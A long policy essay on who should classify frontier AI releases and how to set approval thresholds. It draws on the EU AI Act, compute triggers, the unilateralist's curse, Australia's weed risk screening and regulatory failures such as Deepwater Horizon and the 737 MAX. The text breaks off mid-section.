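Representative Lori Trahan is a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). She argues that oversight should happen where people can see and question it. A civilian agency could more easily publish its criteria and cover biology as well as hacking, but it would still need the NSA's help with the classified parts of a hacking test.

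### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that outsiders check the evidence before the government makes the final decision. It suggests giving this work to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already do security work for the Defense Department. It expects the extra time and cost to be manageable because these centres have suitable staff and secure facilities.

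The model for this is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorizing cloud computing services for its own use. Independent assessors examine a service, and officials then decide whether to authorize it. Normally the cloud company hires and pays its assessor, which creates the same problem as with the food panels. The research centres would avoid this because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

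However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to report that the NSA's test was badly designed if the department would soon decide on the centre's next contract. The government could reduce this problem by paying for assessments from a separate budget and requiring the director to give Congress written reasons for overruling an assessor. Secrecy need not prevent that, since congressional committees already receive classified reports.

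### Expert panels

The AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must name the provider and give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, or designate the model as posing systemic risk, which places the extra duties described earlier on its provider.

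The panel can make the Commission consider a model that the Commission has overlooked or would rather avoid, though the panel does not classify models itself. This is a useful protection against under-classification. But if the panel knows only what is public, it will usually become suspicious of a model after its release. To protect against irreversible releases, the panel would need to see the provider's test results before release.

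A panel's independence also depends on who chooses its members. The American flavouring industry's trade association runs a standing panel that has evaluated 3,016 substances. The FDA separately permits 1,256 of these as flavourings and prohibits 20. The other 1,740 reached the market through the panel's judgement. A panel chosen by a whole industry has less reason to please any one manufacturer than the panels in Neltner's study, but it still has reason to please manufacturers in general. The Commission appoints the EU's panel, and the Act requires members to be independent of AI providers. This may exclude some of the people who know frontier models best, since many work for the companies that build them.

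### Numerical triggers

A numerical trigger puts an activity on the approval track automatically when a measurement passes a set figure. The best-known triggers in AI law use training compute, the number of calculations a computer performs to train a model. Developers can estimate this before training starts, and regulators can apply the rule without testing anything. The AI Act sets its figure at 10²⁵ operations and California sets its at 10²⁶, although neither leads to an approval requirement.

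A compute threshold goes out of date, sometimes quickly, because better methods produce the same abilities with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 3 per cent of the original computing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, rivalled leading closed models on many tests after training with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the European threshold. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the parameters the model uses for each token (37 billion) by the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion), then by six.

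Computing also gets cheaper, so ordinary models start to exceed the threshold. Only a few models exceeded 10²⁵ operations when European legislators chose that threshold in 2023, but Epoch AI has since counted more than 30. A fixed threshold can therefore under-classify an efficient dangerous model and over-classify a wasteful harmless one. Training compute also doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as better tools or more time for the model to work on each problem. China's proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters has similar weaknesses.

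The AI Act allows for some of this. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. The threshold therefore determines who must argue first, and it is better suited to that than to settling the classification. Legislators who write a number into a statute should at least give it an expiry date, because agencies rarely revise their rules.

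### Combining them

An authority can use each kind of body for the part of the work it does best. It could require a classification from developers above a low numerical threshold and from anyone who plans to publish the weights of a model above a modest level of ability. The developer would propose a track and submit its evidence, and an assessor paid by the authority would check the evidence. The agency would then decide and publish its reasons, and an expert panel could ask it to reconsider.

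The authority also needs a rule for disagreements. If the assessor disputes the developer's claim that a harm is recoverable, an activity whose first step is irreversible should wait until they settle the dispute. A hosted system whose harms are recoverable at small scale could start with few users in the meantime. This rule gives the developer a reason to prefer hosting.

### Which level of government should decide

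Different governments can each have a classifying body, so a scheme also has to settle whose decision counts. Local decisions work well when any harm would stay local. When Utah let software renew prescriptions, the patients were in Utah and the state could end the agreement. Another state could watch the results before deciding whether to do the same, with its own patients as a rough comparison group.

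Who classifies a risk should depend mainly on where the potential victims are, rather than where the users are. A city could sensibly run a trial of software that handles its own planning applications, but it should not decide alone whether residents may use an unrestricted hacking model, because they could attack a hospital in another country. Local trials also require the developer to prevent people elsewhere from using the system. Anthropic's difficulty with checking nationality in June suggests that this can be hard, although approximate location is easier to check than citizenship.

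The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models across the Union, while national authorities supervise most specific uses. This division roughly matches how far the harm could spread. Even the EU is too small a jurisdiction for published weights, though. Any jurisdiction that allows their release in practice allows it for everyone, because someone in Brazil can download a file as soon as a developer in Belgium uploads it.

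### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed groups in which any member can take an action that affects all of them. In their model, everyone wants only the common good but estimates the value of the action with some random error. A harmful action goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value enough to take it. If each of *N* members has a probability *p* of making that mistake, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

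Suppose ten jurisdictions consider a dangerous release of model weights, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A single authority with the same error rate, deciding for all ten, would allow it only 10 per cent of the time. This difference arises even if no jurisdiction is corrupt or careless. Competition to attract developers would make each jurisdiction more likely to make the mistake.

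The calculation assumes that the jurisdictions' errors are independent. If they all relied on one test and always reached the same answer, the chance that at least one would allow the release would be 10 per cent, as for a single authority. If half of each jurisdiction's risk came from a flaw in a shared test and half from its own mistakes, the chance would be about 45 per cent. Real jurisdictions read each other's reports and often use similar tests, so 65 per cent is probably too high for ten jurisdictions that each have a 10 per cent chance of error.

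Giving every jurisdiction a veto creates the opposite problem. If the release is safe and each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is also about 65 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the others support.

A majority vote avoids both problems if errors are independent. If six of the ten had to agree before a developer could publish, they would wrongly allow a dangerous release about 0.015 per cent of the time and wrongly refuse a safe one about 0.16 per cent of the time. But with the half-shared risk described above, the majority would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, because a flaw in the shared test would mislead everyone at once. Jurisdictions that vote together should therefore use different tests where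 they can.

It is also unclear who should vote. Limiting the vote to countries able to publish such a model leaves out most of the people the model could harm. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, this limit may also leave out those who chose not to develop the ability because they thought it too dangerous. But a country that intends to publish regardless of the result arguably should not have a vote that binds the others.

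No such vote exists for AI, and Bostrom and colleagues note that obeying national laws only moves the curse from individuals to nations. An authority acting alone can still correct for it by assuming that it is the most optimistic of the group and asking whether it would still approve. In one of their examples with a group of four, a member should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by a full standard deviation of the error in such estimates. More simply, an authority about to allow a release of model weights that others have refused should find out why they refused and treat their refusals as evidence that it may be wrong.

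Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, since much progress came from people their contemporaries opposed. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. This concession is central to the reply in a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and they observe that the curse is milder when someone can undo the action. The historical argument therefore supports letting Utah try things that other states would refuse, but gives much less support to letting one state authorize the publication of dangerous weights.

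### Attempts to decide together

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release, with enough access for outside experts to assess the risks. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they also wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to consider creating an international body to set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds. Such a body could let countries decide jointly about published weights.

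The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because the leading open-weight models come from those two countries. If every other country refused a dangerous release, but these two each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly allowing it, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one of them did. That is much lower than 65 per cent, but the signatories cannot reduce it further without the United States and China.

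Sharing evidence is easier than sharing a decision, though governments can obstruct both. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British examiners can therefore test American models before release again, if the developers agree.

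A second set of tests is most valuable when a release has to pass both. If each government independently misses a danger 10 per cent of the time, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. But AISI cannot stop an American company from publishing a model, so its results help only if the developer or the American government acts on them. AISI also depends on access that the American government has already interrupted once. Britain could make its tests more dependable by negotiating a written agreement that lets American developers share models before release and requires either government to give several months' notice before ending it.

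## Setting the threshold when the test makes mistakes

Even two careful governments will sometimes both misjudge a release. A classifying body therefore has to decide how likely danger must be before it requires approval. It can set this threshold by comparing the harm from requiring approval for a safe release with the harm from letting a dangerous one proceed without approval.

### The rule for one decision

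Let *p* be the probability that a release is dangerous. If the authority stops a harmless release, the mistake costs *d*. If it allows a dangerous one, the mistake costs *H*. Requiring approval therefore has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*d*, and not requiring it has an expected cost of *pH*. The authority should require approval when the second is larger, which happens when

*p* > *d* / (*d* + *H*)

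The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *d*. If *H* is 9 times *d*, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if *H* is 99 times *d*, it is 1 per cent.

Whether a model needs prior approval can depend on how the developer releases it. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a needless approval process does 1 unit of harm. If the developer publishes the weights and the model is dangerous, the harm is 1,000 units. The threshold is then about 0.1 per cent, so publication needs approval. If the developer instead hosts the model and can switch it off after 10 units of harm, the threshold is about 9 per cent, so the model can start on the experimental track.

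Reviewing a harmless release also does much less harm than refusing it, because review usually only delays it. The authority therefore needs a lower threshold for review than for refusal. If reviewing a harmless release does 1 unit of harm, refusing it does 20 and allowing a dangerous release does 1,000, the authority should review any release with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, but refuse it only if the chance still exceeds about 2 per cent after review. This assumes that reviewers would stop every dangerous release. If they would stop only 70 per cent, the authority should use 0.7*H* in place of *H* when it decides whether to require review.

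An examiner can't observe *p* directly and has only the result of a test that is sometimes wrong. AI regulators have little experience of how often such tests are wrong, much less than regulators of imported plants have with theirs.

### How Australia screens plants

Most imported plants do no harm, but a few escape from gardens and farms and spread. They then reproduce without the importer's help, much as other people go on copying a model's weights. People have deliberately brought about 30,000 plant species to Australia since European colonization, according to Pheloung's *Use of the weed risk assessment tool in Australia's approach*. About 2,700 introduced species, including some that arrived by accident, now grow wild there, and about 300 have become serious weeds.

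In 1997 Australia adopted the Weed Risk Assessment, which Paul Pheloung and two colleagues described in a 1999 journal article. It applies to plant species that are not yet in the country, or are present only in a limited area and under official control. An assessor answers up to 49 questions about where the plant grows, whether it has become a weed elsewhere, and how it lives and reproduces. Most answers add or subtract one point, but some count for more. For example, an aquatic plant gets 5 points and a highly domesticated one loses 3. The government accepts a plant scoring below 1 and rejects one scoring above 6. A plant scoring from 1 to 6 needs further evaluation.

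The scoring puts the burden of proof on the importer. Smith (1999), who tested the system in the thesis *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, points out that most applications are likely to start with 5 or 6 points, because people want to import plants that suit the Australian climate and that they intend to spread. If the assessor cannot answer the two main climate questions, the plant gets the maximum score for them. To be accepted, it then needs at least five more reassuring answers than worrying ones. If the assessor cannot answer the minimum number of questions, the Australian Department of Agriculture puts the plant in the "further evaluate" group.

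Between 1997 and 2003 the government assessed nearly 1,000 proposals. It accepted 46 per cent, rejected 30 per cent and could not decide on 23 per cent.

Researchers have tested the system in places including Hawaii, Florida and the Czech Republic, using plants whose behaviour they already knew. Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008) averaged the results in *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* and found that the system correctly identified 90 per cent of major invaders and 70 per cent of plants that did not invade.

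### Why most rejected plants are harmless

Those figures do not show how likely a rejected plant is to be a weed, which also depends on the base rate, the proportion of all proposed plants that would become weeds. Smith estimated that this was between 2 and 5.6 per cent for deliberate introductions to Australia. At 2 per cent, 20 out of 1,000 proposed plants would become weeds. A test that correctly classifies 85 per cent of each group would reject 17 of the 20 weeds and 147 of the 980 harmless plants. Only 17 of the 164 rejected plants, about one in ten, would have become weeds. For more than half of the rejections to be correct, the test would have to classify more than 98 per cent of each group correctly.

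Smith developed this objection with Mark Lonsdale and Jim Fortune in *When to Ignore Advice* (1999), which compares predicting weeds with predicting earthquakes. The low base rate also means that few accepted plants become weeds. In the same example, the test accepts 836 plants and only 3 of them become weeds, so an accepted plant is about a fifth as likely to be a weed as an unscreened one.

The real accuracy may be lower than the tests suggest. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, lists several reasons. Researchers often design a system with one set of species and then test it on part of the same set. They may also already know which plants are weeds when they answer the questions. In the original Australian test, four of the five assessors had also helped decide which of the 370 species counted as weeds. And a plant that looks harmless today may become invasive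 much later, in some cases after hundreds of years.

A test that works well on average can also work badly for some groups. When Smith used published lists to decide which plants were weeds, the system accepted no harmless species from the grass or daisy families. Among legumes, it correctly identified only 40 per cent of the weeds and 28 per cent of the harmless species. An AI authority should likewise check error rates separately for each kind of model and danger, since a test that works well for hacking may work badly for biology.

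### Whether screening still pays

A test that is usually wrong when it rejects something can still be worth using if weeds do enough damage. Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, compared the damage that Australia's screening prevents with the trade in harmless plants that it blocks. They counted costs and benefits over periods from 10 to 500 years, because people rarely eradicate an invader and its damage continues. Screening produced a net benefit under every reasonable assumption they tried. They used low estimates of the damage and high estimates of the value of ornamental plants, so the true benefit was probably larger. However, they assumed that the screening was nearly 90 per cent accurate, according to *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006), a university's account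 of the study.

On Gordon's less favourable figures, with a base rate of 2 per cent, a system that stops 90 per cent of weeds and 30 per cent of harmless plants would stop 18 weeds and 294 harmless plants out of 1,000. It would be worth using only if letting in a weed cost more than about 16 times as much as losing a harmless plant. That seems plausible for a serious weed. Gardeners who cannot buy one new shrub can usually buy another, while Smith cites an estimate that controlling weeds cost Australian farming more than 3.3 billion dollars a year.

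*Weed risk assessment* (2012), a review in the *Journal of Applied Ecology*, however, concludes that these systems are usually too inaccurate for such low base rates, even after counting the costs and benefits of each decision. It recommends putting more effort into finding and managing weeds after they arrive, because there is often a long delay between a plant growing wild and becoming invasive. The disagreement is partly about how accurate the tests are and partly about how well managing weeds after arrival works. Responding after release is a much weaker option for published model weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

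Later economic studies of plants have mostly favoured screening. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an analysis which found that the Australian system became profitable within a decade and would save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years. The University of Georgia's *Screening horticultural imports* describes a model that uses a rule much like the threshold rule. The model estimates the probability that a plant will become a weed, then weighs that probability against the average cost of a new weed and the sales lost by excluding harmless plants. The researchers put the net benefit at $80,000 to $140,000 or more per species assessed.

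### The same calculation for AI releases

Suppose developers propose 1,000 releases of model weights, of which 20 are dangerous. A screen catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 10 per cent of the rest. It therefore catches 18, misses 2 and wrongly stops 98. Developers could truthfully complain that about five in six of the authority's 116 stops were wrong.

Screening is still better than allowing everything if preventing 18 harms is worth more than 98 wrong stops, which means that one averted harm must be worth more than about 5.4 wrong stops. The threshold rule gives the same answer. A release that fails the screen has an 18 in 116 chance of being dangerous, or about 16 per cent, and stopping something with that chance of danger is right if *H* is more than 5.4 times *d*. (This leaves out the cost of running the tests. The authority has to test about 56 releases for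 each harm it averts.)

The screen also stops being useful when *H* is too large relative to *d*. Of the 884 releases that pass, 2 are dangerous, so a release that passes still has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If *H* is more than 441 times *d*, the authority should stop every release, including those that pass. If *H* is less than 5.4 times *d*, it should allow every release, including those that fail. The screen therefore affects the decision only when one harm is as bad as between 5.4 and 441 wrong stops.

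Both limits move with the base rate:

| Dangerous releases per 1,000 | Caught | Wrongly stopped | Share of stops justified | Screening beats allowing everything if *H*/*d* exceeds | Stopping everything beats screening if *H*/*d* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% | 111 | 8,991 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% | 22 | 1,791 |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% | 5.4 | 441 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 2.1 | 171 |
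| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1 | 81 |

Nearly all releases are harmless in every row, so the authority wrongly stops about the same number each time, but the number of harms it prevents varies.

An authority can raise the base rate by choosing what to screen. If a simple measure of ability could exempt 800 of the harmless releases and none of the dangerous ones, 20 of the remaining 200 would be dangerous. The same screen would then stop 18 dangerous releases and 18 harmless ones. This is a good use for the numerical triggers described earlier, if the authority sets them low enough to avoid exempting dangerous releases.

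The effect of improving the screen depends on which error it reduces. If the screen wrongly stopped 5 per cent of harmless releases instead of 10, there would be 49 wrong stops, and screening would be worthwhile once a harm was 2.7 times as bad as a wrong stop, down from 5.4. Catching 99 per cent of dangerous releases instead of 90 would lower that break-even point only from 5.4 to 4.9, but it would cut the expected number of missed dangers from 2 to 0.2. Developers will mostly press for fewer wrong stops, but catching more dangerous releases is worth more where a miss is permanent and very harmful.

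### What the plant evidence can't supply

The arithmetic applies to anything a regulator can screen, but the accuracy figures do not. Smith found that the best predictors of whether a plant will become a weed are where it already grows and whether it has invaded other places. The 2012 review suggests that more elaborate assessments may predict no better than a plant's past invasions and a comparison of climates. Australia's success therefore depends heavily on plants having already been introduced in other countries. A new frontier model has no such history, and publishing its weights makes them available everywhere at once.

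Evidence about related models is a partial substitute. The Australian questionnaire asks whether other species in the same genus are weeds, and an examiner could similarly ask how people have misused a model's predecessors. If the developer has hosted the model for some months, its records of attempted misuse are also evidence. Neither source shows what people would do with weights they can alter, or what a more capable model would make possible for the first time.

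It will also take a long time to find out how accurate an AI screen is. *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops* argues that the only way to establish a method's reliability is to compare its predictions with what happened, which is difficult for genetically modified plants because regulators have assessed so few. There are even fewer frontier models. Even if 100 comparable releases had caused no disaster, the true rate could be almost 3 per cent. In practice, the releases would not be very comparable, because each generation of models can do things the previous one could not.

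Refusals are harder to check, because nobody can observe whether an unpublished model would have done harm. But rivals often publish a similar model within months. An authority should record each refusal and compare it with what people do with the rival's model. If they do little harm with it, the authority may have set its threshold too low or given too much weight to a particular test.

The largest difference is in *H*. Even for plants, some harm has no price. Smith cites research that blames competition from weeds for the extinction of four native Australian species. Still, economists can calculate an average cost from hundreds of past weeds. Nobody can do that for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, and there may be no worst-case figure that an authority could defend as an upper limit. As *H* grows, the threshold approaches zero. If officials could assume unlimited harm,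 they would have to refuse every release, because every release carries some chance of danger.

The authority can avoid some of this difficulty by using the rule in reverse, to find how large the harm must be to justify refusal. Suppose the examiners think a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and that wrongly refusing it would cost €10 million (*d*). Refusal is right if the harm would exceed about €10 billion, so the authority only needs to judge whether the harm is above that figure. Help with a pandemic virus would clearly be above it, while help with writing fraudulent emails might well be below. The result is still sensitive to the probability, which is often a guess, and it may also be hard to put an upper limit on *d* if the model could save lives.

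When examiners disagree about the probability of danger, the authority should use the average of their estimates. If half of them put it at 0.1 per cent and the other half at 10 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent. An authority that instead chose 1 per cent as a compromise, because it is ten times the low estimate and a tenth of the high one, would allow releases that the rule would stop.

### What to do with doubtful cases

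Australia's "further evaluate" group exists because harmless and harmful plants often get the same score. In Smith's example, the common oat and a grass declared a noxious weed both score 1. If an authority had to accept or reject everything with that score, it would either admit the weed or ban a major crop.

An importer whose plant falls into this group can provide more information or pay for a trial of the plant after it enters the country. Smith thought the group did more harm than good and should be abolished. More information seldom changes the score enough to move a plant out of the group, and a trial means growing a potential weed in the country it might invade. Smith cites reports from Britain, where companies testing genetically modified crops broke the conditions so often that the government's advisers began to name them publicly. Some left too little space around their crops,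 and inspectors found seed outside the permitted area. Trials are also slow. One British study of oilseed rape ran for three years at three sites, but other ecologists calculated that it would have needed at least ten years to judge the risk of invasion. Smith expected most doubtful plants to stay in the group indefinitely, which would in effect reject them without an explicit decision.

Others have tried to shrink the doubtful group instead. Gordon and colleagues found that a second screening tool reduced it by more than 60 per cent on average. In the tests described in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008), the doubtful share fell from 27 to 10 per cent. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness* (Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung, 2006), which brought together a critic of the system and its main designer, also found that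 having three outcomes makes sense if mistakenly admitting a weed is very expensive.

A third outcome should work better for AI than for plants, because a developer can end a trial of a hosted model, as long as nobody steals the weights. Hosting keeps both choices open while examiners run a second test on privately altered copies of the weights.

A regulator with limited time and staff has to choose which releases to test again. Suppose it retests the 116 releases that failed in the earlier example, using a second test that is equally accurate and makes independent errors. This would clear about 88 of the 98 harmless releases, but also about 2 of the 18 dangerous ones, so it is worthwhile only if one dangerous release does less harm than 49 wrong stops. Retesting the 884 releases that passed would probably catch both of the remaining dangerous ones but wrongly stop about 88 harmless ones,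 which is worthwhile only if one dangerous release does more harm than 49 wrong stops. For moderate harms, then, developers who fail should get a second test, while for catastrophic harms, developers should have to pass both tests before publishing. If the two tests share a flaw, the second is less useful in either case.

Smith's objection about indefinite delay still applies, so the authority should say when the extra evaluation will end and what happens if it is inconclusive. If publishing a model's weights might do permanent harm, the developer could keep hosting the model without publishing them, and could apply again when the authority has a better test.

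## When irreversible harms were treated as recoverable

A threshold works only if somebody checks cases against it. In the five cases below, a company or an agency gave something dangerous a lighter review than it needed because the harm looked unlikely, easy to contain or easy to correct. All five are American and went wrong, so they show how light review fails but not how often. People died in two of the cases, but nobody has shown that the maize or the reactor leak injured anyone. Each case also involved bad engineering or weak oversight, which a stricter classification might not have fixed.

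### Deepwater Horizon

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of what they approve. An agency writes a full impact statement if the effects could be significant, and a shorter assessment if it is unsure. It needs neither for actions in a "categorical exclusion", a class that normally has no significant effect. In the 1980s the Interior Department created exclusions for exploration plans and drilling permits in the central and western Gulf of Mexico. These exclusions did not cover plans for "relatively untested deepwater" or for new or unusual technology.

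The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, decided which plans qualified for exclusion from detailed environmental review. In 2009 its regional office applied an exclusion to BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well. It then used a second exclusion for four drilling permits, approving the last on 15 April 2010, the day BP requested it.

According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010), the Minerals Management Service (MMS) staff who reviewed BP's plan looked at shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries but did no new analysis of oil spills, because MMS reasoned that it had already studied them when it planned the leasing programme and the lease sales. In those earlier studies, MMS had considered spills of more than 10,000 barrels and expected oil from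 deep wells to degrade before it reached the shore. BP's plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, but MMS's environmental documents did not mention that figure. MMS had also judged what was foreseeable from past spills in US waters, so its probabilities left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that blew out in 1979 and leaked for nine months.

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed for 87 days. A federal court later found that about 3.2 million barrels had reached the Gulf.

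In June 2010 the government began requiring offshore operators to describe potential blowouts and worst-case spills in their plans. In August, less than four months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Department of the Interior stopped exempting similar deepwater drilling from detailed environmental review under exclusions it had adopted 24 years earlier.

Reviewers disagreed about how careless MMS had been. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* counts four times when MMS addressed the well's environmental effects, including two full impact statements. Legal Planet (2010), an environmental law blog, called the early spill analysis cursory and over-optimistic. The Council on Environmental Quality chose not to judge whether the analyses were adequate.

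Exempting the Deepwater Horizon well from a fuller environmental review in 2009 probably did more to lengthen the spill than to cause it. A presidential commission traced the blowout to bad cement, a misread pressure test and poor management, and a 2009 review could not have caught mistakes that crews made in the last days of drilling. But it might have made someone ask how to cap a well under 5,000 feet of water. The Minerals Management Service had known since 2000 that stopping a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days, and had decided it did not need further research before approving more wells.

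### The Boeing 737 MAX

Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require aircraft manufacturers to rate how bad each possible system failure would be. A "major" failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure must be about 10,000 times rarer, and it must be impossible for a single fault to cause one. The rating determines how much backup and proof a system needs, much as a track does.

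Boeing rated MCAS, the software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorized to act on the agency's behalf. According to Good Morning America, critics thought this arrangement created a conflict of interest.

Boeing treated a potentially fatal fault in the 737 MAX as recoverable. It rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within about four seconds. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing also portrayed MCAS as a modification to an existing system and did not share critical changes to it with the FAA, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing,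 FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. One change let the software move the tail's stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but that key certification engineers did not.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots of the correct procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The FAA's analysis suggested that without the repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

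The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 Max three days after its second crash, four and a half months after the first. The grounding lasted 20 months. Before lifting it, the FAA required the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, to use data from two sensors, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported. In December 2020, Congress limited the FAA's ability to delegate work on safety-critical systems.

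The House Transportation Committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Republicans on the committee did not endorse the report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. Earlier that year, a panel appointed by the Transportation Department concluded that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. Investigators also disagreed about how much the pilots' actions contributed to the second crash.

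Relying on one sensor was an engineering mistake, but Boeing's rating of the failure had allowed it. CBS News reported that the committee's investigators found the FAA had judged the aircraft compliant with existing standards although it was plainly unsafe. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, those same standards would have prohibited relying on one sensor. Classification contributed much more directly to the disaster here than at Macondo.

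### San Onofre's steam generators

The US regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets a nuclear plant's operator change the plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change passes eight tests. One requires the operator to keep to the methods of safety analysis described in the plant's official safety report. If the change fails any test, the operator must apply for a licence amendment. NRC staff then review the application, and the public can request a hearing.

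Southern California Edison applied the tests itself when it replaced the steam generators at its two San Onofre reactors in 2010 and 2011. These generators pass hot water from the reactor through thousands of thin tubes to make steam. Edison sought amendments for some related technical limits but concluded that it could install the generators without one.

*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), an internal NRC review, describes how Edison switched computer programs but assessed the switch as an adjustment within a single method. The NRC's inspector general also found at least 14 changed methods that Edison's first screening did not mention. NRC inspectors had looked at Edison's evaluation in 2009 and raised no objection.

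In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators began to leak. Edison estimated that the radiation dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit. But more than 100 tubes in that reactor had worn badly after less than a year of use. The designers had underestimated how severe conditions inside the generators would be, and the tubes had vibrated against one another. The leak did no permanent harm to anyone's health, but in June 2013 Edison closed both of the power station's reactors for good.

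The NRC never changed the classification. In May 2013 one of its licensing boards ruled that the process for restarting the plant amounted to a licence amendment, which would have subjected the restart to something like prior approval. Edison announced 25 days later that it would close the plant, and the Commission then vacated the ruling. Dapas and colleagues concluded that the regulation was still adequate, even for large components, and recommended better training and clearer guidance.

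In *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), the inspector general examined whether Edison needed a license amendment and whether reviewing one would have exposed the steam generator problem. The report found "no assurance" that the 2009 inspection had reached the right conclusion, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. A former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office thought Edison should have applied for an amendment, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. But the NRC's follow-up inspections had found Edison's decision not to apply consistent with the regulation.

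Dapas and colleagues argued that the regulation determines only when an operator must ask permission. Checking the design is a separate duty, and nobody had noticed the design error when Edison applied the eight tests. They describe the regulation fairly, but applying for permission might still have exposed the error. A private blog, *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014), reproduces interviews in which a former regional administrator said that reviewers would have questioned one design limit. It allowed the flow inside the generator to be up to 95 per cent steam, when no other plant exceeded 90. Another former official replied that about 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under the same regulation without such trouble.

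The eight tests compare a change with the existing licence. They do not measure how hard a mistake would be to undo, so an operator could apply them correctly and still put an expensive, permanent commitment on the lighter track.

### Metal-on-metal hips

Since 1976, US law has put the riskiest medical devices in class III, and these normally need the FDA's full approval, based on clinical evidence. But Congress made an exception for types of device already on sale that year. A new device "substantially equivalent" to one of them could go through a lighter process, called 510(k), until the FDA required full approval for that type.

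In 1982, an FDA advisory panel thought performance standards would be enough to make artificial hips with a metal ball and a metal socket safe. The FDA disagreed and put them in class III, the high-risk category, in 1987, according to its 2013 proposal in the Federal Register. But it did not order full approval, so manufacturers still had an easy route to market.

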